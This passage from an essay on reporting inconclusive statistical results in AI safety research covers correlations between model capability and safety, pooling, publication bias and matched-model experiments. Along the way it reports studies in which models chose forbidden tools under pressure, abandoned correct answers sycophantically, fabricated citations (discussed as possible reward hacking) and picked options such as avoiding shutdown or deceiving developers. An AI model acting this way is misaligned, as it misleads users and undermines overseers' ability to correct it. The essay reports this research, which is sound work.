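"Not supported" is ambiguous in another way, because readers can take it to mean "rejected". Fukui predicted that the effect of the safety instruction would change at a different rate once half the agents had it. The prediction would count as supported if a model with a bend at 50% scored more than 2 points better than a straight line on a measure of fit that penalises complexity. The model with the bend scored 1.5 points better on one index and 1.9 points worse on the other. Fukui called the prediction not supported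 and concluded that "there is no safe dose."

Concluding that no safe range exists requires positive evidence against one, which the comparison doesn't provide. The 16-language study had no groups in which between 0% and 30% of agents were safety-instructed, so it could easily have missed a safe range at low shares. Fukui also concedes that the study may have lacked the power to detect thresholds in individual languages.

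In a later experiment, Fukui told agents to address one another by name, expecting this to reduce a second index, "collective pathology", in Japanese-speaking groups. The index rose by 0.33 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.41 to 1.16. The label "not supported" is accurate, but Fukui also describes the intervention as clearly harmful, even though the interval includes a moderate benefit as well as a large harm. Pathology was significantly higher than in groups with no instructions at all (p = 0.04), but those groups also lacked the safety instruction, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of using names.

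### "Not met"

Sion used more cautious labels. The study gave a language model a text description of branching routes and recorded its internal activity just before it chose one. The study then tested whether a probe, a small separate model trained on such recordings, could identify a stop on the route not taken. Under the plan, the result would be "insufficient" if too few cases qualified, "met" if the probe reliably beat all four simpler methods, and "not met" otherwise.

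The 293 pairs of route descriptions were enough cases. The probe got both members of a pair right 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method that used only features of the text and the model's choice. The interval for the difference was −22.0 to −12.9 percentage points, so the verdict was "not met".

The label "not met" means that a specific prediction failed a test fixed in advance, but it doesn't show by how much. The verdict would have been the same if the probe had beaten the text-based method by 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 11. The plan allowed the label "insufficient" only when the sample was too small, not when the interval was wide, so it had no label for an ambiguous result from a large enough study.

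The label also doesn't explain why the prediction failed. Sion left open whether the information was inaccessible in the model's activity or the probe was unable to read it. Follow-up work suggested that the probe was at least part of the problem, because it couldn't reliably identify even labels that appeared in the prompt. The prediction clearly failed its statistical test, but the research hypothesis that the model represents the route it doesn't take remained undecided.

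In a redesigned experiment where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the new probe scored 47.9% (p = 0.75). But it failed a check on information it should have been able to detect, so Sion called the result inconclusive. An improved version passed the checks and then scored 52.1%, with an interval from 48.0% to 55.7% (p = 0.18), and Sion changed the label to "not detected".

The change was justified because a null result is more informative when the probe is known to work. But without a smallest accuracy of interest, readers can't tell whether "not detected" means "too small to matter". They can treat the hypothesis as rejected for this probe if they care only about accuracies of 60% or more, but not if they care about 52%. Sion estimated that a final test on 600 new families of route descriptions would have only about 35% power if the true advantage were 2 points, and decided not to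 run it. It would probably have produced another non-significant result that readers could mistake for a refutation.

### The dispute over verdicts

Some statisticians would drop most of these labels. In *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, a 2019 comment in Nature signed by more than 800 people, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane called on researchers to stop sorting results into significant and non-significant. They argue that this sorting leads people to read non-significant results as "no effect" and to see conflicts between studies whose estimates agree. They would keep p-values and intervals, but they want researchers to discuss all the values inside an interval. They accept thresholds for some specialised decisions, such as factory quality control. For the running example, they would presumably have the team discuss everything from −0.26 to 0.45,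 note that values near 0.11 are the most compatible with the data, and give no verdict.

Those who replied defended error control. John Ioannidis argued in the medical journal JAMA, in *The Importance of Predefined Rules and Prespecified Statistical Analyses* (2019), that without rules fixed in advance, researchers would have more freedom to interpret results to suit their biases. The philosopher Deborah Mayo had long defended Neyman–Pearson tests, which Mayo (1992) describes as rules that assign every possible outcome to one hypothesis or another, with error probabilities that follow from the rule. In *P-value thresholds: Forfeit at your peril* (2019), she argued that a claim hasn't been tested unless some outcome would have counted against it.

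Each side has support from one of the two AI papers. Fukui's fixed threshold gave an uncertain result a favourable label because it ignored the interval. But Sion's fixed rule prevented the first experiment from being presented as a success, even though the follow-up work found faults in the probe that could have served as an excuse.

The four-way rule avoids the worst error that the Nature comment describes, because it doesn't treat a non-significant result as "no effect" by default. But it can still give different labels to nearly identical evidence. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.35 is inconclusive and one of 0.37 is positive, so the label can't replace the interval. A verdict is most useful when someone has to act on the result, for instance by dropping a benchmark, or when a team has made a prediction that the study should be able to reject. If nobody has to make a decision, the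 interval alone is enough.

*On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) recounts that Fisher proposed the 5% level in 1926 as a way to screen out weak results. He considered a fact established only if a properly designed experiment reached that level nearly every time it was run. By that standard, a hypothesis about capability and safety that one study supported would still need to pass the same test on new panels of models.

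## How should an inconclusive result be reported?

Researchers should report an inconclusive result by giving the correlation with its confidence interval and stating that the data fit both no relation and a relation large enough to matter. In the running example, it would be wrong to report either "no correlation" or "a weak positive relation". Studies of other fields suggest that researchers often misreport such results.

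### How common misreporting is

The most detailed recent count of how often articles misinterpret a non-significant result as the absence of an effect comes from psychology. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examines the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. Each section included at least one of the article's own non-significant results. The researchers picked out a statement about such a result, and two coders judged whether it implied that the effect doesn't exist.

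They estimate that 80.9% of such articles may make this mistake (95% interval 76.2% to 84.9%). This figure includes past-tense statements about a study's own participants, such as "there was no difference" between two groups, which some authors may intend as shorthand for "no significant difference". The estimate falls to 57.9% (53.9% to 61.8%) if it includes only claims about people in general, such as "men do not have more self-control than women". Only about 5% of articles explicitly discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

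Both figures are rough. The coders agreed 79% of the time on whether a statement was a misreading, but only 58% of the time on the finer distinction that the stricter figure depends on. When an article contained several statements, the researchers chose the most revealing one, which was often the faulty one. The figures therefore describe articles, not the share of all statements that are wrong.

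The broad measure was 81.9% in 2009, 84.6% in 2015 and 78.0% in 2021, and the stricter one fell from 62.3% to 55.5% over the same period. None of these changes was significant. On the broad measure, the odds of a misreading in 2021 were 0.78 times those in 2009, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.28, so the odds could have halved or risen by about a quarter. Murphy and colleagues write that the result "may well reflect a statistical power issue" and don't conclude that nothing changed.

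In animal research, authors make stronger claims about non-significant results in titles than in results sections. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) classified how such results were described in 283 articles.

| Part of the article | "No effect" wording | "Not significant" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Results section | 41% | 52% |
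| Abstract | 63% | 26% |
| Title | 84% | 0% |

The abstract claimed "no effect" for 67 of the 119 results that authors had correctly called non-significant in the results section. Farrar and colleagues suspect that word limits and the incentive to make bold claims cause this. They selected only articles with a negative claim in the title or abstract, and only 44 titles contained one, so these figures don't describe animal cognition papers in general.

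Neither study covers AI safety, and nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of AI papers. The nearest is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, which found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A common fault in AI evaluation may therefore be more basic than misreading a non-significant result, namely interpreting a difference or correlation without any interval. There is also little reason to expect AI researchers to read non-significant results better than psychologists do. In a survey reported in *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), participants had substantial difficulty interpreting p-values in examples from language technology, including one above 0.05.

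### How three AI papers word a weak correlation

Sehwag and colleagues called capability "largely decoupled" from the propensity to misbehave, based on a correlation of about 0.10. If that correlation covers all 12 models they list, the confidence interval calculated earlier is −0.50 to 0.64, and a study of 12 models can reliably detect only correlations of 0.73 or more. The benchmark's 5,874 tasks make each model's score precise (the main scores varied by only about a point across three runs), but they don't increase the number of models in the correlation.

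They also offer evidence that doesn't depend on the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a top performer on LMArena, chose the forbidden tool in 79.0% of scenarios under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4, also highly rated, did so in 12.2%. This comparison shows that high capability doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not that ρ is close to zero, because exceptions are common even when a relation is fairly strong. If capability and safety had a correlation of 0.5, the more capable of two models would still be less safe about a third of the time.

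Among models from the same developer, the larger model sometimes misbehaved less than the smaller one and sometimes more. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved less than the smaller o3-mini (10.5% vs. 33.2%), and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models misbehaved less than the smaller one (55.4% vs. 66.5%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved more than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash (79.0% vs. 68.0%).

As in the animal studies, the wording gets bolder in the more prominent places. In the running text, Sehwag and colleagues report "only a mild positive correlation". The heading above it drops even the word "largely" and declares capability "decoupled from safety propensity". They go on to call propensity an "orthogonal axis of evaluation", which would mean a correlation of zero. A more accurate version would be:

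> Some highly capable models misbehave often under pressure. Across 12 models, the estimated correlation between capability and misbehaviour was too imprecise to show whether the two are related.

Their main recommendation, that developers treat low propensity as a goal of its own, still holds after this change because it depends only on capable models sometimes behaving badly.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) describes a similar result much better. Jittham asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and then told them they were wrong. Each model abandoned a correct answer in between 13.0% and 27.5% of trials. Jittham suspected a ceiling effect, in which a model that already calls nearly every review genuine has little room to shift further toward that answer. The correlation between a model's initial tendency to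 call reviews genuine and its rate of abandoning correct answers was −0.16 (p = 0.77).

In an appendix, Jittham gives an approximate interval of −0.85 to 0.70 and calls the result "inconclusive, not evidence against the ceiling effect". Jittham adds that detecting a correlation of 0.50 would take about 29 models. The published scores support this caution. The correlation becomes +0.54 if GPT-4.1, which classified 92.5% of reviews as genuine at the start, is excluded, and −0.70 if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is excluded instead.

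The rest of the paper is less careful. In the main text, Jittham says that the same correlation gives the ceiling effect "only suggestive support". In another appendix, Jittham uses it to claim that the starting tendency does not straightforwardly predict giving in. The abstract doesn't mention the correlation but states that more capable models show larger shifts under pressure. If the reasoning models count as the more capable ones, that holds in only one of the three pairs tested. Jittham also suggests that future work use at least 15 to 20 models, although a study of 20 models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.59 or more.

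*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more consistent. It compares ten models' capability with their robustness to 100 repeated attacks and calls the association "statistically indeterminate". It repeats this in a table of its claims, where it says that ten models "cannot constrain the direction or magnitude" of the association. The printed scores give a correlation of 0.23, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.75. The paper would be even clearer if it gave these numbers next to its conclusion, but it leaves the calculations to a supplement.

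### What to include

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations in which researchers state how they chose their sample size, what effects they could detect, how they handled multiple comparisons and whether their observations are independent. For a correlation across models, nine items cover these questions. The middle column assumes that the running example's 30 models come from six developers, as in the earlier calculation, and that the team planned a single test.

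| Item | Running example | Reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models (n) | 30, from six developers | Readers can check every other figure |
| Unit of analysis | One model, with its average score on each benchmark | Prompts and reruns don't count as extra models |
| Correlation | Pearson r = 0.11 | The estimate exists even when it isn't significant |
| 95% interval | −0.26 to 0.45, or −0.45 to 0.61 allowing for shared developers | It shows which values of ρ remain plausible |
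| Exact p-value | 0.56 | "p > 0.05" could mean 0.06 or 0.96 |
| Minimum detectable correlation | 0.49, or about 0.70 allowing for shared developers | It shows what the study was likely to miss |
| Smallest correlation of interest | 0.3, chosen in advance | Without it, "inconclusive" has no clear meaning |
| Exclusions | None | Dropping one model can change a small panel's result |
| Number of tests | One | A correlation picked from 20 is weaker evidence |

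Researchers often omit some of these. Of the 283 animal cognition articles, 81 gave no exact p-value for the result in question. Murphy and colleagues found no article among their 599 that specified the smallest effect of interest.

A report of an inconclusive result should give the interval before the p-value, because readers may take a p-value of 0.56 on its own to mean "no effect". *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces software for small AI evaluations, puts intervals and effect sizes first and keeps p-values mainly because many journals and researchers expect them.

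The same approach works when the null result is a count. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent test prompts. The team should report "0 of 520" with a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%, not that the model "does not produce harmful answers". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that this result is 0.77 times as probable if the harm rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes these two low rates. A laboratory can do this calculation before running the test to find out what a clean result would let it claim.

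### Sample wording for the running example

In the results section, the team could write:

> Across 30 models, capability and safety had a Pearson correlation of 0.11 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.45, p = 0.56). The interval contains both zero and 0.3, the smallest correlation of interest, so the result is inconclusive. Allowing for similarity among models from the same developer widens the interval to between −0.45 and 0.61.

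The minimum detectable correlation belongs in the methods section, because it depends on the size of the panel and not on the result. Wang and colleagues also report theirs next to their null results, which helps readers who skip the methods.

For the abstract:

> It remains unclear whether more capable models are safer: across 30 models, the correlation was 0.11 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.45).

If space is short, the abstract can omit the p-value, since the confidence interval already shows that the result isn't significant. The abstract should keep the interval, because many readers won't read the rest of the paper.

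For a headline:

> Test of 30 AI models leaves open whether more capable ones are safer

"More capable AI is no safer, study finds" would be shorter and more striking, but it reports a finding that the study didn't make.

### Five faulty sentences

The fourth row uses a hypothetical correlation of 0.33 across 30 models, because nobody would describe the actual result's p-value of 0.56 as close to significant.

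| Faulty sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|
| There is no correlation between capability and safety. | The correlation was 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.45. |
| Capability does not affect safety. | This study can't show whether more capable models tend to be safer. |
| We did not find a correlation. | The correlation was not significant (p = 0.56), but values of ρ up to 0.45 remain plausible. |
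| The correlation showed a trend towards significance. | The correlation was 0.33 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.62, p = 0.08). |
| The correlation would have been significant with more models. | A panel of 30 models can reliably detect only correlations of 0.49 or more. |

"There is no correlation" is false for the 30 models, whose scores have a correlation of 0.11, and unproven for AI models in general. The rewrite gives the estimate with an interval that shows how uncertain it is.

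The sentence "Capability does not affect safety" has two faults. The present tense turns one panel's result into a claim about all models, and Murphy and colleagues count this kind of claim in their stricter figure. "Affect" is also a causal word, which a correlation across models can't justify.

Even specialists disagree about how to interpret "we did not find a correlation". Murphy and colleagues generally accept "we did not find an effect" as correct, since it leaves open that the researchers missed something. Farrar and colleagues list the same words as an example of "no effect" wording. Readers may not choose the careful interpretation, so it is safer to state which correlations remain possible.

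The phrase "a trend towards significance" wrongly implies that a finished study's p-value is moving below 0.05. Testing more models could raise the p-value as easily as lower it, especially if ρ is near zero. Such phrases may also keep these results from being counted as non-significant. Only 5.6% of the non-significant p-values that Farrar and colleagues extracted from the animal cognition articles lay between 0.05 and 0.10, a smaller share than in any of their simulations. They suspect that authors often describe such results as "trends" and interpret them as if they were significant.

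The last faulty sentence assumes that r would stay at 0.11 as the panel grew. Murphy and colleagues come close to recommending such a sentence when they ask authors to explain that non-significant findings "most likely mean that they just need to get more data", on the grounds that true effects are almost never exactly zero. But a correlation can be real and still too weak to matter, and a larger panel might show that this one is. Following their advice would replace one unsupported conclusion with another. Stating what the panel could detect is enough.

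### Calling 0.11 a "weak positive relation"

Reporting a "weak positive relation" between capability and safety claims too much, as does reporting "no correlation". The relation may not be positive. If ρ were −0.11, so that more capable models were slightly less safe, about one in eight panels of 30 models would still give a correlation of 0.11 or more. The relation also may not be weak, since the data are compatible with values of ρ as high as 0.45.

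The phrase accurately describes the 30 models. But a paper about AI models in general should give the interval in the same sentence, so that readers don't take "weak" and "positive" as findings about ρ.

Sehwag and colleagues make both mistakes in one sentence of their chart's caption. They call 0.10 a "weak positive correlation" and infer from it that capability and propensity are largely decoupled.

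## What can an inconclusive result still support?

A result that is inconclusive about one claim can still rule out others, guide a decision and add to a pooled estimate. The correlation of 0.11 across 30 models doesn't show whether more capable models are safer, but it is good evidence that a company shouldn't use the capability score in place of the safety test.

### Claims that the interval excludes

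A company could try to save money by replacing its safety test with a capability ranking, but that works only if the two scores put models in nearly the same order. If the scores are bivariate normal, even a correlation of 0.45, the highest in the 95% interval, would mean that they put only about 65% of pairs of models in the same order. A substitute would need a correlation more like 0.8, which raises that to about 80%.

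The next table compares several claims with two intervals. The first (−0.26 to 0.45) treats the 30 models as independent, and the second (−0.45 to 0.61) allows for shared developers.

| Claim | Correlation it requires | Independent models | Shared developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability can replace the safety test | 0.8 or more | Excluded | Excluded |
| Capability accounts for at least a quarter of the variance in safety | 0.5 or more in size | Excluded | Not excluded |
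| More capable models are clearly less safe | −0.3 or less | Excluded | Not excluded |
| More capable models are clearly safer | 0.3 or more | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Capability and safety are unrelated for practical purposes | Between −0.3 and 0.3 | Not established | Not established |

After the correction for shared developers, the result supports only the first exclusion. Even if the correlation were 0.61, the upper limit of the wider interval, ranking by capability would put only about 71% of pairs in the correct order.

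Finding that capability scores can't replace a safety test doesn't show that the safety test is any good, since they couldn't replace a test scored by coin toss either. If the safety test is noisy, capability may correlate somewhat more strongly with the underlying behaviour than with the test's scores.

Some claims about a particular set of models don't depend on the correlation ρ. In the 18-model panel of Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B came first at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour. Someone choosing among those 18 models would get a different ranking by switching benchmarks. Leaving out one developer's models could shift the correlation between the two scores a good deal, but the rankings still disagree for the models tested. Both scores were reliable enough that noise in the questions is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

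### Decisions when the errors have different costs

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe a statistician who must take one of two buses to catch a train. One bus arrives in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, and the difference is far from significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first bus, because it has the better estimated chance of arriving in time and the choice can't be postponed the way a scientific conclusion can. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* gives the same rule for medical spending, which is to compare average net benefits whether or not the difference is significant.

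In AI safety, the choice is often whether to run another test. Imagine a company with one model that has passed its safety test and a newer, more capable model that nobody has tested. The company can assume that the new model is at least as safe, or it can test it. There are two possible errors:

- **False reassurance:** the company skips the test and the new model is less safe. Say this costs 4 units.
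- **False alarm:** the company tests a model that turns out to be fine. This costs 1 unit, the price of the test.

For simplicity, assume that the test costs 1 unit whatever the result and always detects a less safe model in time to fix it at no further cost. The formula for pairs gives the chance that the new model is less safe.

| If ρ is | Chance that the new model is less safe | Expected cost of skipping the test | Cost of testing |
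|---|---|---|---|
| −0.26 | 58% | 2.3 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 46% | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 35% | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |

Testing costs less than skipping the test for every correlation in the interval. Skipping it would be cheaper only if the chance of a less safe model were below 25%, which would require a correlation above 0.71. Even the wider interval that allows for shared developers excludes correlations that high. The company can therefore justify the test without taking a position on whether capability and safety are related.

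The decision would be less clear if a false reassurance cost only 2.5 units. Testing would then be cheaper at a correlation of 0.11 (1 against 1.16) but more expensive at 0.45 (1 against 0.88). By the argument of Vickers and colleagues, the company should test for now because the best estimate favours it. The uncertainty matters instead for deciding whether a larger study is worth paying for before the next release.

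A company that prefers to decide by significance test should at least check the error rates it is accepting. With 30 models and the usual 0.05 threshold, a test misses a true correlation of 0.3 about 64% of the time, but gives a false positive only 5% of the time when there is no correlation. *Justify Your Alpha* recommends choosing a threshold that minimises the combined error rate or balances the two error rates. Balancing them here would take a threshold of about 0.29 and make each error rate about 29%, so no threshold can make both errors rare for a correlation of that size with only 30 models.

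### Should inconclusive results lead to precaution?

AI developers have taken precautions without first establishing a danger. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international expert report, major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

The case for making this the default is that an unnecessary safeguard can usually be removed, while a serious accident can't be undone, and conclusive evidence may come too late to prevent one. Small studies are also inconclusive most of the time, so anyone who acted only on significant results would rarely act. Vickers and colleagues give a medical example in which a prediction model would spare 9 in 100 men an unnecessary biopsy. Their imagined study of 600 patients would need four or five times as many to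 have reasonable power to show the benefit. They add that calls for "further research" helped to delay curbs on tobacco and pollution.

One argument against adding a safeguard for every danger a study can't rule out is that a study of 30 models fails to rule out a great many. The list of safeguards would be endless, and money spent on one is not available for another. Safeguards can also have drawbacks, such as making models refuse harmless medical questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm.

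The default also affects who has an incentive to run a small study. Because a small study rules out less, it helps people who want restrictions when the default is precautionary, and it helps a developer who only has to report "no significant harm" when the default is the opposite. It seems best to put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily run the larger study, which for a new AI model is usually its developer.

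A precaution is easiest to defend when it is cheap and reversible, like one more round of testing, and the possible harm is severe and irreversible. An expensive, permanent restriction based on a correlation of 0.11 is much harder to defend. In both cases, the company or regulator should state the costs it assumed and set a date for reviewing the decision. Otherwise people may later take the safeguard's existence as evidence that the danger was real.

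### Pooling several small studies

Suppose three teams each test 30 different models on the same two benchmarks, and each finds a correlation of 0.11. A pooled estimate weights each study's Fisher-transformed correlation by n − 3:

pooled z = Σ(nᵢ − 3)zᵢ / Σ(nᵢ − 3)

standard error = 1 / √Σ(nᵢ − 3)

The pooled z is still 0.110, but its standard error falls from 0.192 to 1/√81 = 0.111. The 95% interval for ρ narrows to between −0.11 and 0.32. The 90% interval, from −0.07 to 0.29, is just inside ±0.3, so the pooled data pass an equivalence test that no single study of 30 models can pass. The result is still narrowly inconclusive under the stricter 95% rule, but a fourth study with the same correlation would lower the upper limit of the 95% interval to 0.29.

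This calculation assumes that all three studies estimate the same ρ. If they use different benchmarks or different kinds of model, the true correlations may differ, which would make the pooled interval too narrow. Three studies are too few to estimate how much the correlations differ.

It also assumes that the studies don't share models, which is a real problem in AI research because most teams test the same few well-known systems. If a panel happens to include an unusually safe and capable model, every study that reuses the panel will have the same accident in its data. When the correlations being pooled are weak, the errors in two such studies correlate at roughly

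(correlation between their capability scores) × (correlation between their safety scores) × (share of models in common)

Suppose the teams use slightly different benchmarks, so that their capability scores correlate at 0.9 and their safety scores at 0.8. With identical panels, the errors correlate at 0.72.

| Evidence, with r = 0.11 in each study | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|
| One study of 30 models | −0.26 to 0.45 |
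| Three studies of the same 30 models | −0.23 to 0.42 |
| Three studies with 20 of their 30 models in common | −0.19 to 0.39 |
| Three studies with no models in common | −0.11 to 0.32 |

Three studies of the same 30 models provide about as much information as one study of 36 models. They show whether the result depends on the benchmark, but not how other models would have performed. A pooled analysis of published studies should therefore list the models in each study and count repeated models once.

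### Missing null results

Pooling overestimates a correlation when non-significant results are less likely to be published. Suppose the true correlation ρ is 0.11, many teams each test 30 independent models, and every significant result is published but only one in ten of the others is. The published correlations would then average about 0.24, more than twice the true value. If only one in a hundred of the others were published, the average would be about 0.36.

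Adding more published studies makes this worse, because it narrows the interval around the wrong number. In the one-in-ten case, a typical set of ten published studies would give a pooled interval from about 0.12 to 0.35, which excludes the true correlation. About 56 studies would have been run to produce those ten published ones.

Selection this strong is realistic, at least in political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to classify the findings of about 100,000 articles from more than 150 journals. Fewer than 2% of the statistical articles reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% highlighted a significant one. They estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to enter the published record. That range depends on assumptions about how often real effects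 exist and how well studies can detect them. It also combines several causes, since researchers may abandon a null result or leave it out of the abstract, and journals may reject it.

*Learning from Null Effects* tracked what happened to registered studies of nudges, which are small changes to how people are offered a choice. None of the 16 published papers reported mainly null results, and only one of 19 working papers did. Another 40 studies had no public results. Some of these were probably unfinished, but many of the missing null results are likely to be among them.

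There is less evidence about AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because journals reject them, writing them up takes time, and few people cite them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve fluid flow equations. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison.

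The same paper cites evidence that the problem is partly fixable. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Teams that choose Registered Reports may test riskier hypotheses, so bias may not explain the whole gap. The simplest contribution a small AI safety study can make is to publish every correlation the team computed, with n and the list of models, so that people who pool the evidence later can use even an inconclusive result.

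### Choosing the next study

Adding models is the right choice if the question is about models in general, such as whether a buyer can expect more capable models to be safer. The added models should come from developers not represented in the first panel. Better measurement helps if the existing scores are unreliable, but it can't make up for a small panel.

The most informative study of what causes safe behaviour may need only a handful of models. Researchers can make two versions of one model that differ in a single respect, then compare them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two OpenAI models with the same architecture, data and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other to give the safest useful answer. The paper also compares two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in the same way but also in architecture,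 data and general ability. Only the matched pair isolates the effect of the safety training method, because any of these differences could explain a gap between the products.

Pairing also removes most of the variation that makes panels uninformative. Suppose safety scores vary among unrelated models with a standard deviation of 15 points, while chance differences between two versions of the same model have a standard deviation of only about 4. To detect a 5-point effect of a training method with 80% power, a team would need about 280 unrelated models, half of them trained with the method. With matched versions, it would need about eight pairs, provided the effect is similar in every model.

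Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether models behave worse because their training text is full of stories and warnings about dangerous AI. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI. Then they gave each version thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned (for example, avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers).

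| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices | Misaligned choices on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as found | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out questions covered scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents. After the models were further trained as assistants and prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the unchanged version. Its average score on seven capability benchmarks was only slightly lower (0.45 against 0.49). So safety scores can change a great deal while capability scores barely change. A correlation across a panel could not have established this.

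The harmful effect of documents about misaligned AI is much less certain. The rise was only 6 points, from 45% to 51%, and it disappeared on the held-out questions. After assistant training, the model trained on these documents behaved better than the unchanged one. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because a run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Their error bars cover eight prompt wordings, so they don't measure how much two identically trained models would differ. Such differences could plausibly explain the 6-point rise, but are unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%.

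Such an experiment can't show whether other models would react in the same way, even with thousands of extra questions. Tice and colleagues studied one architecture at one size, far smaller than today's leading models, and measured choices between two written options rather than actions.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared three base models, which had completed only their first stage of training, with later versions of the same models that had learned to follow instructions. Each model answered 900 questions, with and without a request for citations. The request raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% among the later versions, but lowered it from 9% to 1% among the base models. Since only the prompt changed, the request must have caused both shifts.

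Naboulsi then added three models, including a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Asking it for citations raised fabrication from 48% to 72%, so the fall seen in the first three base models doesn't hold for all base models. The odds ratio comparing the effect in the two groups dropped from 102 (interval 49 to 211) to 6.8. The first interval was far above 6.8 because tens of thousands of answers had made it narrow without making the three base models any more representative. The rise among the later versions hardly changed.

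The study was inconclusive about its main question, whether models fabricate citations because training rewards answers that merely look well sourced. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven", because ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern. A within-model experiment can identify only the effect of the factor it changes, and this one never changed the reward.

The running example poses a difficulty because nobody can change "capability" by itself. A team could take six open models from different developers, give each one extra training in mathematics, and measure safety before and after. If safety rose in all six, or fell in all six, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.03. The team would then have evidence about how that kind of training affects similar models. It still wouldn't know whether the more capable models on the market are safer, which was the question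 behind the correlation of 0.11.
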